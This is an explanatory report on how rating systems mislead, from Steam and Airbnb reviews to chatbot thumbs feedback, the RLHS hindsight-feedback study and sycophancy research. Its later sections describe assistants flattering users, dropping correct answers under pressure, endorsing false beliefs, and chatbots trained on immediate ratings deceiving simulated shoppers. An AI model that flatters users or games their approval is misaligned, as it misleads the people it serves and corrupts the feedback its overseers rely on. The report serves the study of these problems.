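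More reviews are therefore not always better. Sterner (2026) warns in a survey of the research, *Biases in online reputation systems*, that adding reviews reduces random noise but may worsen systematic errors such as selection bias.

### Social pressure, retaliation and visible scores

Some biases arise because a rating affects another person. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden argue that people feel pressure to give high ratings because a low one could hurt the person they are rating. As more people give five stars, four stars starts to look like a bad rating, which adds to the pressure to give five. Average ratings can then keep rising even if the service stays the same.

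Fear of retaliation has a similar effect where both sides rate each other. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) ran an experiment on Airbnb in which neither host nor guest could see the other's review until both had submitted one. More people posted reviews, and retaliation decreased.

Chatbot users needn't fear retaliation, and no driver or host loses income when they give a thumbs-down. They might still be polite to a friendly chatbot, but these studies did not test that.

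Reviewers also adjust their ratings to match the ones they can see, which researchers call herding or conformity. Askalidis and Malthouse describe an experiment on a news site in which a single arbitrary upvote raised comments' final scores by 25 percent on average. In Karaman's study, guests who posted unasked saw the hotel's average rating next to the review form, and those who responded to a request did not. Among guests who had privately given a 2 out of 10, 96 percent of those responding to a request posted the equivalent one star, compared with 60 percent of those who posted unasked. The hotel group filled in the equivalent rating for guests it had asked, so some of them may have left it unchanged. But guests who could see the average adjusted their ratings more when their own opinion was further from it, which is good evidence of conformity.

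Herding of this kind can't affect private thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users don't see how others rated the same answer. This advantage over public reviews is smaller than it seems, because in Karaman's data conformity made unprompted reviews more representative by pulling extreme ratings towards the middle.

### Steam's prompt after three hours of play

Hotel ratings mainly help people choose where to stay, but companies also use chatbot ratings to find out whether an update has made the product worse. The most detailed evidence on how asking for ratings affects this use comes from Steam, Valve's store for PC games. Steam's ratings resemble thumbs data because players either recommend a game or don't, and developers keep updating games after people buy them.

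On October 30, 2019, Steam began asking players whether they wanted to review games they had recently played. Reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000. In a study from November 2026, Chen and colleagues analysed 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games, each of which records how long the reviewer had played. Valve doesn't publish when the prompt appears, but it's fairly obvious from the data that it appears at 180 minutes of play. After the launch, players wrote 2,316 reviews at 179 minutes and 11,163 at 180 minutes. Before the launch, they wrote 3,255 at 179 minutes and 3,390 at 180 minutes.

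There were 4.25 times as many reviews in the half hour of play just above the three-hour mark as in the half hour just below it. The share of positive reviews also jumped by 7.4 percentage points at the mark. Subtracting the 0.8-point jump that existed before the launch leaves 6.6 points as the estimated effect of the prompt. This method, called a difference in discontinuities, works because players with 2 hours 50 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes of play should otherwise be very similar.

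The team estimates that 96.4 percent of the added reviews were positive, compared with 85.9 percent of reviews written just below three hours of playing time. Across all playing times, positive reviews per game rose 2.81-fold, while negative reviews rose 1.25-fold.

The prompt barely changed the ranking of games at first. With 50 reviews per game, the correlation between players' ratings and critics' scores on Metacritic was 0.42 before the launch and 0.41 after it. With 200 reviews per game, it fell from 0.42 to 0.39, and then to 0.35 in 2021 and 2022. The study can't show whether the prompt caused the later decline, because many games had changed after the critics reviewed them.

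The ratings became much less responsive to changes in players' opinions. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play, before the prompt appears, to track how new players' opinions of each game changed from month to month. Before the launch, when these early reviews became 10 points less positive, reviews written at three to four hours dropped by about 7.3 points. After the launch, they dropped by only 1.8 points. For reviews written at two to three hours, the drop shrank much less, from 8.1 to 6.4 points.

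### Why a score near its ceiling moves less

Part of this loss is arithmetic. Let $L$ be the number of positive reviews, $V$ the number of negative ones, $R$ the positive share, and $x$ the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive:

$$R = \frac{L}{L+V}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{L}{V}$$

Since $L/V = e^x$, the positive share can also be written as $R = e^x/(1+e^x)$. Differentiating this gives

$$\frac{dR}{dx} = \frac{e^x}{(1+e^x)^2} = R(1-R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad dR = R(1-R)\,dx$$

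The factor $R(1-R)$ is largest when half the reviews are positive and shrinks to zero as the share approaches 100 percent. The same change in the balance of praise and complaints therefore moves a high score less. For example, suppose that a bad update doubles the number of complaints for every positive review:

| Score before | $R(1-R)$ | Score after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 53.8% | 16.2 |
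| 80% | 0.16 | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 96.1% | 1.9 |

A developer might ignore a fall from 98 to 96 percent, although it reflects the same shift in opinion as a fall from 70 to 54 percent.

The other part of the loss comes from the people who responded to the prompt. In each game's worst months, 81.4 percent of reviews at two to three hours were positive, compared with 88.1 percent in other months. For the added reviews, the figures were 96.1 and 97.0 percent. On the log-odds scale, which removes the effect of the ceiling, the positive share of the added reviews still fell only about half as much. That estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about a fifth as much to the same amount. Chen and colleagues attribute roughly equal parts of the loss to the ceiling and to these reviewers, whose ratings changed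 less.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that Chen and colleagues apply to ratings, separates two reasons a smoke alarm might stay silent during a small fire. Its sensor may be broken, or someone may have set it to go off only in thick smoke. The first is a problem with sensitivity, which is how well the evidence distinguishes a real change from ordinary variation. The second is a problem with the criterion, which is how much evidence is needed before the system responds.

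Both can be calculated from the hit rate $H$, which is the share of real declines that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate $F$, which is the share of normal periods that do:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 16 percent becomes about −1. An alarm that catches 50 percent of declines and goes off in 16 percent of normal months has a sensitivity $d'$ of 1 and a criterion $c$ of 0.5. If someone raises its threshold until it catches only 16 percent of declines and goes off in 2.3 percent of normal months, its sensitivity is still 1 but its criterion is 1.5, so it misses far more declines even though the evidence is the same.

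Steam's labels change at fixed scores, whether or not Steam is prompting players. A game drops from "Very Positive" to a lower label, for instance, when its score falls below 80 percent. Chen and colleagues applied these boundaries to reviews from just above and just below three hours. They counted a downturn when the positive share of a game's early reviews fell at least 10 points below its recent median.

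| | Just below three hours, before | Just below, after | Just above three hours, before | Just above, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downturns that lowered the rating tier | 47% | 41% | 42% | 12% |
| False alarms in calm months | 18% | 11% | 14% | 8% |
| Criterion | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.25 |

After the launch, the tier caught 12 percent of downturns above the threshold, down from 42 percent. Just below the threshold, it caught nearly as large a share as before. These percentages come from only 72 downturns before the launch and 32 after, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the extra loss above the threshold runs from a loss of 50 percentage points to a slight gain.

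The reviews seem to have lost less information than the label. The correlation between early reviews and those just above the threshold fell from 0.36 to 0.22, but it also fell just below the threshold, from 0.40 to 0.30. The difference between the two declines was too small to distinguish from zero. When the team compared equal numbers of reviews from both sides, the decline above the threshold was larger. Each review therefore gave less information about change, but the much larger number of reviews made up for most of the loss.

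Changing the boundaries can catch some of the missed downturns, but it also causes more false alarms. In the team's reconstruction of the score that shoppers saw, the label caught 9 percent of downturns after the launch, with false alarms in 3 percent of calm months. No other rule the team tried caught more at that false-alarm rate. A rule that allowed false alarms in 10 percent of calm months caught 27 percent of downturns. Keeping an old rule worked less well. Flagging a fall of five points caught 34 percent of downturns before the launch but only 5 percent afterwards.

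A downturn in these tests means that new players liked a game less, not necessarily that the game got worse. As a check, the team identified 143 failures that developers had acknowledged in announcements, such as outages and lost progress. Scores in early reviews barely changed after these failures. The score across all reviews fell by 2.9 points after failures that followed the prompt's launch, compared with 1.0 after earlier ones, so the prompt did not hide them. The failures mostly led to more complaints, and the prompt had added far fewer complaints than praise. However, the result depends on only 25 usable failures after the launch.

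### Requests for feedback in chatbots

OpenAI says that when it tests a new ChatGPT model on a small number of users, it collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. It relied heavily on such results in April 2025. It has also planned a test phase for users who volunteer to give feedback before a release. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic or experienced than other users, so their ratings could have the same selection bias as unprompted reviews.

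In a side-by-side comparison, users choose between two answers, as paid annotators do, so the effects of topic and mood cancel out. Users also can't give feedback only on answers that delight or annoy them, although they may be able to ignore the request. But the comparison shows only which answer is better, so it doesn't reveal when a broken search tool has spoiled both.

OpenAI has not explained how it decides which users to ask, or when. Chen and colleagues expect that prompts would affect feedback buttons on AI assistants as they did Steam's ratings, but they have no data from assistants. An invented example shows how the problem could arise. Suppose a chatbot asks for a rating after the tenth message, and everyone who gets that far answers truthfully. An update makes the chatbot worse, and dissatisfied users start to give up sooner:

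| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 300 |
| Share of satisfied users who reach the prompt | 70% | 70% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who reach the prompt | 40% | 15% |
| Thumbs-up | 560 | 490 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 45 |
| Approval | 87.5% | 91.6% |

Satisfaction has fallen from 80 to 70 percent, yet approval has risen by four points. If dissatisfied users had kept leaving at the old rate, approval would have fallen to 80.3 percent and the company would have noticed. The number of people who reached the prompt fell from 640 to 535, so a company that tracked it would have a warning. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse, 2017) suggests asking buyers at random. Doing the same with users would also avoid the problem, provided the company could still reach those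 who had left.

Someone who quits a game after an hour probably didn't enjoy it, but someone who leaves a chatbot after one message may have got what they needed. A request for a rating after ten messages would miss these satisfied users and reach people whose problem was still unsolved, along with people who were chatting for company. The ratings could therefore make the chatbot look better or worse than it is, and the direction might differ between coding help and casual conversation.

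A change in prompting can also hide a problem that a company would previously have caught. Suppose a company investigates whenever approval drops by five points. Without prompting, 75 percent of ratings are positive. An update that causes 50 percent more complaints for every thumbs-up lowers approval to 66.7 percent, so the company investigates. The company then adds a prompt that attracts contented users, and approval rises to 95 percent. An equally bad update now lowers approval only to 92.7 percent, which is too small a drop to trigger an investigation. If the added users also react less to changes, as Steam's did, the drop will be even smaller.

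The company could measure changes in log odds instead of percentage points, which would make the two updates look equally bad. But this doesn't remove the noise. With $n$ ratings, the standard error of the log odds is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,R(1-R)}}$$

With 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the log-odds of approval is 0.073 at 75 percent approval and 0.145 at 95 percent. The company would need about four times as many ratings at 95 percent to measure a change in the log-odds equally well, because thumbs-down ratings are much rarer.

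The same arithmetic affects training. The raw score of a reward model that predicts clicks is already on the log-odds scale, so the ceiling doesn't compress it. If engineers use the predicted probability as the reward instead, an improvement from 95 to 98 percent adds only 3 points, while an equal improvement in log odds, from 50 to 72 percent, adds 22. Training would then put relatively more weight on improving answers that divide users than on improving those most users already like.

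## Rating an answer before its consequences are known

Users may rate a chatbot's answer before they know its consequences. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter can tell at once whether the draft reads well, but may not know for months whether sending it was wise. By then, their thumbs-up may already have helped to train the next model. This is a form of measurement bias, because users rate how the answer looks, while the company wants to know how it turned out. Even if the company asked a random sample of users and every one of them replied truthfully, it could still learn little about some answers.

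### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists distinguish search goods, which buyers can judge before buying, from experience goods, which buyers have to use to find out whether they like them. Stone's *Ask for Customer Reviews at the Right Time* lists paper towels, bottled water and canned soup as search goods, and restaurants, beauty salons and travel as experience goods.

A credence good is hard to judge even after use. If a mechanic replaces a car's gearbox and the car then runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether the old gearbox would have lasted another five years. Medical care is often like this. A patient who takes antibiotics for a cold will probably feel better within a week, but would have recovered anyway, because antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds. The patient may sincerely give the doctor five stars, but the rating isn't evidence that the prescription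 was right.

Chatbot answers include all three kinds:

| Request | When the user can judge the answer | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym for "happy" | On reading it | Search |
| A fix for a spreadsheet formula | After trying it | Experience |
| Advice on which laptop to buy | After weeks of use | Experience |
| An opinion on whether a partner is manipulative | Perhaps never | Credence |

The rating buttons appear with the answer, so users can rate it before they know how it worked out. A user who rates a suggested formula before trying it is rating the explanation. Users may also be unable to see a mistake, as in a booking simulation by Williams and colleagues.

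### When to send a reminder

*Wait Just a Minute* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes two field experiments on how long shops should wait before asking for a review. The first involved 8,123 customers of a South Korean travel site that sells tours and activities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to get a reminder on their phones one, five, nine or 13 days after the tour.

The early reminders backfired. Within a week, 6.32 percent of customers reminded the next day had posted a review, compared with 12 percent of those who got no reminder, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Seeking reviews from online buyers?* (2023). Near Media's *When Is the Right Time to Ask for Customer Reviews?* gives rounded figures for all four intervals:

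| Days after the tour | Posted without a reminder | Posted with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% |
| 9 | 2% | 3% |
| 13 | 1% | 2% |

The difference at nine days was not significant, but the increase at 13 days was.

The second experiment, with 291,954 customers of an online fashion shop, showed the same pattern, but early reminders reduced reviews by much less than in the first. A reminder within 16 to 30 hours lowered the share of customers who posted a review from 7.78 to 7.31 percent. A reminder after two weeks raised it from 1.32 to 2.16 percent.

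Jung and her co-authors think early reminders provoke reactance, a tendency to resist when someone seems to be telling you what to do, while later ones revive a fading memory. The harm from early reminders was greater among younger customers. The team advises companies to find out how long customers usually take to post a review unprompted, and not to send a reminder before then.

That advice doesn't transfer well to chatbots. Many users who rate an answer probably do so within seconds, before acting on it. A company could wait for signs of use, as Steam does when it asks players for a review after about three hours of play, but a chatbot company often can't see whether a user followed the chatbot's advice.

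Stone reports that timing had a negligible effect on the ratings themselves. But the travel site's customers had already taken their tours by the time of the first reminder, so those who heard from the site 12 days later had learned little more about them. The experiments therefore don't show whether a company would get different ratings of tax advice by asking before an audit rather than after.

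Waiting to ask for ratings may also reduce how many people respond. Few customers who had not posted a review after two weeks did so later, even with a reminder. If a chatbot company asked for ratings months after a conversation, the people who responded would know the outcome, which would reduce measurement bias. But they would probably be a small and unusual group, which would increase selection bias.

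### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

The best evidence on ratings of advice that users can't easily check comes from conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values.

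A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for these three kinds of distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, an answer that confirmed a user's delusion of a government plot had severe potential to distort beliefs. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

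Severe cases were rare. Anthropic sampled 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The team then applied the same method to 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 percent of them, whereas complaints far outnumbered praise in WildChat's follow-up messages. The two collections come from different products, but the contrast suggests that people use rating buttons quite differently from follow-up messages.

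The share of thumbs-up varied with the kind of distortion and whether it seemed to have already happened:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher for all three |
| User appeared to have adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User appeared to have adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own | Well below |
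| User appeared to have acted against their own values | Well below |

Users who had adopted false beliefs didn't know that anything had gone wrong. Some wrote that Claude had opened their eyes, and some went on to end relationships or lose money, but most kept believing. Conversations most often risked distorting users' views of what other people were thinking or feeling, which users can seldom check. Most commonly, Claude validated what the user already believed, and people like being agreed with whether or not they are right.

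Users who had acted on Claude's suggestions often knew that something had gone wrong. Many had sent a message written by Claude to a romantic interest or a relative, and regretted it when the reply came. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

The low ratings for distorted actions are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because of how the team defined the category. The team instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to look for regret that the user connected to the AI's influence, and someone who writes that Claude made them do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The category excludes users who sent a message and were happy with the result, as well as users who regretted it but never returned to the conversation. The study also didn't follow the same people from an early rating to a later one.

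### Whether users preferred the misleading answers

Users rated potentially distorting conversations higher, but that doesn't prove the distortion caused the higher ratings. The team had only one rating for a whole conversation, which might contain dozens of answers, and couldn't tell which answers the user liked. It also didn't know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Suppose 85 percent of users approve when Claude confirms their suspicions about a partner, compared with 80 percent across all conversations. If 88 percent of those same users would have approved of a balanced answer, they preferred balance, even though the distorting conversations scored above average.

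The length of the conversations might explain the result. Many of the worst cases ran to dozens of exchanges, and a user who disliked constant validation would probably have left earlier, so those who stayed long enough to be in the sample may have been the ones who enjoyed it. Differences in topic don't seem to explain the result, because Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics.

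Still, if users noticed and disliked these answers, the answers' ratings should have been lower than average. They were higher, so a company can't count on ordinary thumbs-down ratings to reveal the problem.

The team also looked at whether a topic's share of the ratings rose in the same months as its rate of potentially distorting conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users may be drawn to distorting conversations about personal matters. It rests on about 14 months of data, and two quantities that both rise over a year will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

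### A preference model's scores for the same kinds of answer

AI companies don't usually train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the team also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The test used 360 invented conversations, selected from 3,600 because they were especially likely to draw out a distorting answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported the distortion. The team then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that score well with the preference model.

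Suppose that 30 percent of the possible answers to a message are distorting. Choosing at random would leave the share at 30 percent for any N. A preference model that always chose a distorting answer when it could would select one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^N$$

which is 94 percent when N is 8. One that always avoided them would select one only if all eight were distorting, which would almost never happen. The actual preference model behaved much more like random choice. Increasing N neither raised nor lowered the share of distorting answers substantially.

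This is better than one would expect from the thumbs data, but it means training against this preference model would do little to remove such answers. The result applies only to deliberately difficult, invented conversations, and the judgments of what counted as distorting were noisy.

Sharma and colleagues' classification of answers as disempowering is debatable in some cases. In one example, a tired user with a report due had not eaten by early afternoon and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14, but the team's classification counted the first as disempowering. Many people would also prefer the first answer, since the user had asked for a decision about lunch. Sharma and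 colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer.

### Better models and a changing mix of ratings

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause.

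One possible cause is that the models got better at other things. Suppose a company receives 10,000 ratings in a month, including 3,000 about broken code and 200 from potentially distorting conversations. A new model prevents 2,000 of the coding failures, and the users who would have complained about them don't leave a rating. The potentially distorting conversations still account for 200 ratings, but the total is now 8,000, so their share rises from 2 to 2.5 percent.

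Over the period, the share of ratings about software development fell, while the share about mental health and relationships rose. Potential for distortion also became more common within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The share of rated conversations that received a thumbs-up also rose, from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, or from 3.1 to 5.1 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. The increase could reflect better answers, or a change in who left ratings or which conversations they rated.

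User ratings can become a poorer guide for training as a chatbot improves, because the mix of rated answers changes. When a chatbot often writes broken code, many of its ratings concern failures that users can see for themselves. As those failures disappear, a larger share of the ratings is for personal advice, whose quality users are less able to judge.

### Ratings from people who know the outcome

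One remedy is to tell people what happened before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight feedback, and compare it with the usual kind, in which a user has to predict the outcome. Their definitions can be simplified to

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of affairs, such as which features a television has, and $U(s)$ is how well things will turn out for the user. The user's beliefs after the conversation are $b$, and $w$ is a separate simulator's estimate, made without seeing the conversation. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value, because nothing the chatbot writes changes $w$.

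For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one qualifies and the shopper is 90 percent sure the claim is true, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The false answer therefore gets a higher rating than the honest one if the shopper rates the chatbot immediately, but a lower rating, −1 compared with 0, if the shopper rates it after delivery.

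Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a rater can miss by stopping too soon. If satisfaction at each step varies within a range of width $R$, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then ignoring everything after $N$ steps changes the measured difference between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total at stake is 10, and after 50 steps of hindsight the error is at most 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 100, and the error after 50 steps can still be as large as 60. If each step is a week, 50 steps is about a year, which could be more than enough time to judge advice about a laptop but far too little to judge advice about a career.

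The team tested the idea by training small open models as shopping assistants. Each simulated shopper needed a particular feature and had to ask the chatbot about the three products available. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers, simulated the outcomes of their purchases, and chose which of two chatbots had served them better. In one version it judged the chatbots right after the conversation, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. Each version produced 10,000 comparisons for training.

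To measure how well shoppers really did, the team gave −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for none. A suitable purchase earned the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid \$1,000 when \$800 would have been enough got 0.8. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B after training with reinforcement learning or with DPO:

| Training | Shoppers' rating (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
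|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced chatbots with almost perfect ratings, but their customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback, given after the rater sees a simulated outcome, worked even with a cruder simulator. When Llama-2-7B itself predicted the outcomes, the benefit after reinforcement learning was 0.12.

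Simulated shoppers may not behave like people, so the team recruited 200 participants online and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. These chatbots used a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought one then learned whether it met their requirement and chose whether to keep it. Everyone rated the chatbot again.

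| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have judged the two chatbots equal or slightly preferred the worse one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well participants did.

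The experiment tested hindsight under easy conditions. Participants learned a single, clear outcome within minutes. They spent none of their own money, and the researchers had told them what to look for. A person who follows a chatbot's advice about a job or a marriage gets no such clear, quick outcome, and a simulated one would be a guess.

Even in the shopping simulation, hindsight feedback could also miss mistakes, because shoppers learned only about the product they had bought. In one case, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback replied that only the \$950 model had them, although a \$770 model did too. The shopper bought the \$950 model, which did have adjustable racks, so nothing about the purchase would have revealed the mistake.

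## Why users reward agreement

Amazon sellers had to give something away to earn a kinder rating, but a chatbot can please its raters just by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. A common explanation is that people like agreement and companies train models on what people like. Experiments support the first part of this explanation, but they leave real doubt about how much of today's sycophancy comes from training on ratings.

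### Forms of sycophancy

An assistant may give up a correct answer when a user doubts it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user questioned the answer. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions.

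An assistant may also endorse a false belief without pressure from the user. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant accepted the attribution, although it could name Donne as the author when asked directly.

Validating conduct means telling users that they acted well when they didn't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51 percent of the time on average. An assistant can validate users even while contradicting them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" rejects their claim but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

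Flattery is undeserved praise for users or their work. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more positive feedback on the same poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to have written it.

These behaviours don't always occur together. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. The mild and strong versions each validated users in 94 percent of replies. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the mild version ended with the right answer on 45 percent of questions, compared with only 9 percent for the strong version.

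Enthusiasm is a weak sign of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how much people see a chatbot as uncritical, obsequious and excited. Chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic scored far higher than others for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, but only moderately higher for excitement.

### Warranted agreement and courtesy

Users are often right, and an assistant that agrees with them is then simply accurate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Their grading system first decides whether the user's claim is, for example, valid, contested, a matter of values or impossible to verify, and only then judges the response. Some invented cases show where the boundary lies:

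| Situation | Warranted agreement or courtesy | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| A user disputes an answer | Changing it because the user gave a good reason | Changing a correct answer because the user seems annoyed |
| A user feels hurt that a sister didn't call | Acknowledging the hurt | Agreeing that the sister meant to cause it |
| A user shares a first short story | Starting with its strengths, then explaining the main flaw | Calling it ready to publish and leaving out the flaw |
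| A user wants a red kitchen | Helping to choose a shade | Claiming that red kitchens raise house prices |

An assistant is sycophantic when it changes its judgment to please the user, rather than just delivering it courteously. One way to test for this is to change who is asking. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. Without special instructions, the model told both parties they were not in the wrong in 25 percent of pairs, compared with 63 percent for the strongly sycophantic version. The test is imperfect because sometimes neither person is in the wrong.

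The word "sycophancy" also suggests a motive. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) traces it to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal gain. A language model can be sycophantic without having a motive. Batzner and colleagues also point out that sycophancy is hard to separate from personalization. An assistant that explains a disease differently to a doctor and a child is adapting to its user, as long as the facts stay the same.

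### The argument from ratings to sycophancy

The argument that training on ratings causes sycophancy runs as follows:

1. People approve more of answers that agree with them.
2. Ratings record that approval.
3. Training makes a model give more of the answers that earn high ratings.
4. Therefore, training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic.

Even if the premises are all broadly true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people also approve of accuracy. If they value it more than agreement, training on their ratings could reduce sycophancy.

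The early evidence already pointed both ways. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The team then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

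Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, but truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24. If agreement had that weight and truthfulness had a weight of 0.30, a truthful answer that disagreed with the user would beat a false one that agreed about 51 percent of the time. Raters can therefore favour agreement, other things being equal, and still choose the truthful answer slightly more often when the two conflict.

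In another test, the team wrote answers to users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. Raters usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The raters did not hold these beliefs themselves, so the test shows how easily a convincing falsehood can fool an outsider but is weak evidence of how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

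### How people rate an assistant that agrees with them

In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants who got the endorsing chatbot rated its responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They also felt more certain that they had been right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and again rated the endorsing answers higher.

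These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so people may simply have disliked criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared three chatbots that had the same instructions on tone. One was sycophantic, one challenged the user, and one offered several perspectives without taking sides. After 500 people had tried all three, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

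The result also depends on the question asked. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored much higher for emotional support and for making people feel good about themselves, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between these benefits, so a company that treats it as a sign of good advice may be measuring how understood the user felt.

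More sycophancy doesn't always earn more approval. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini:

| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Ratings from users |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
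| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | Not significantly different from no instructions |
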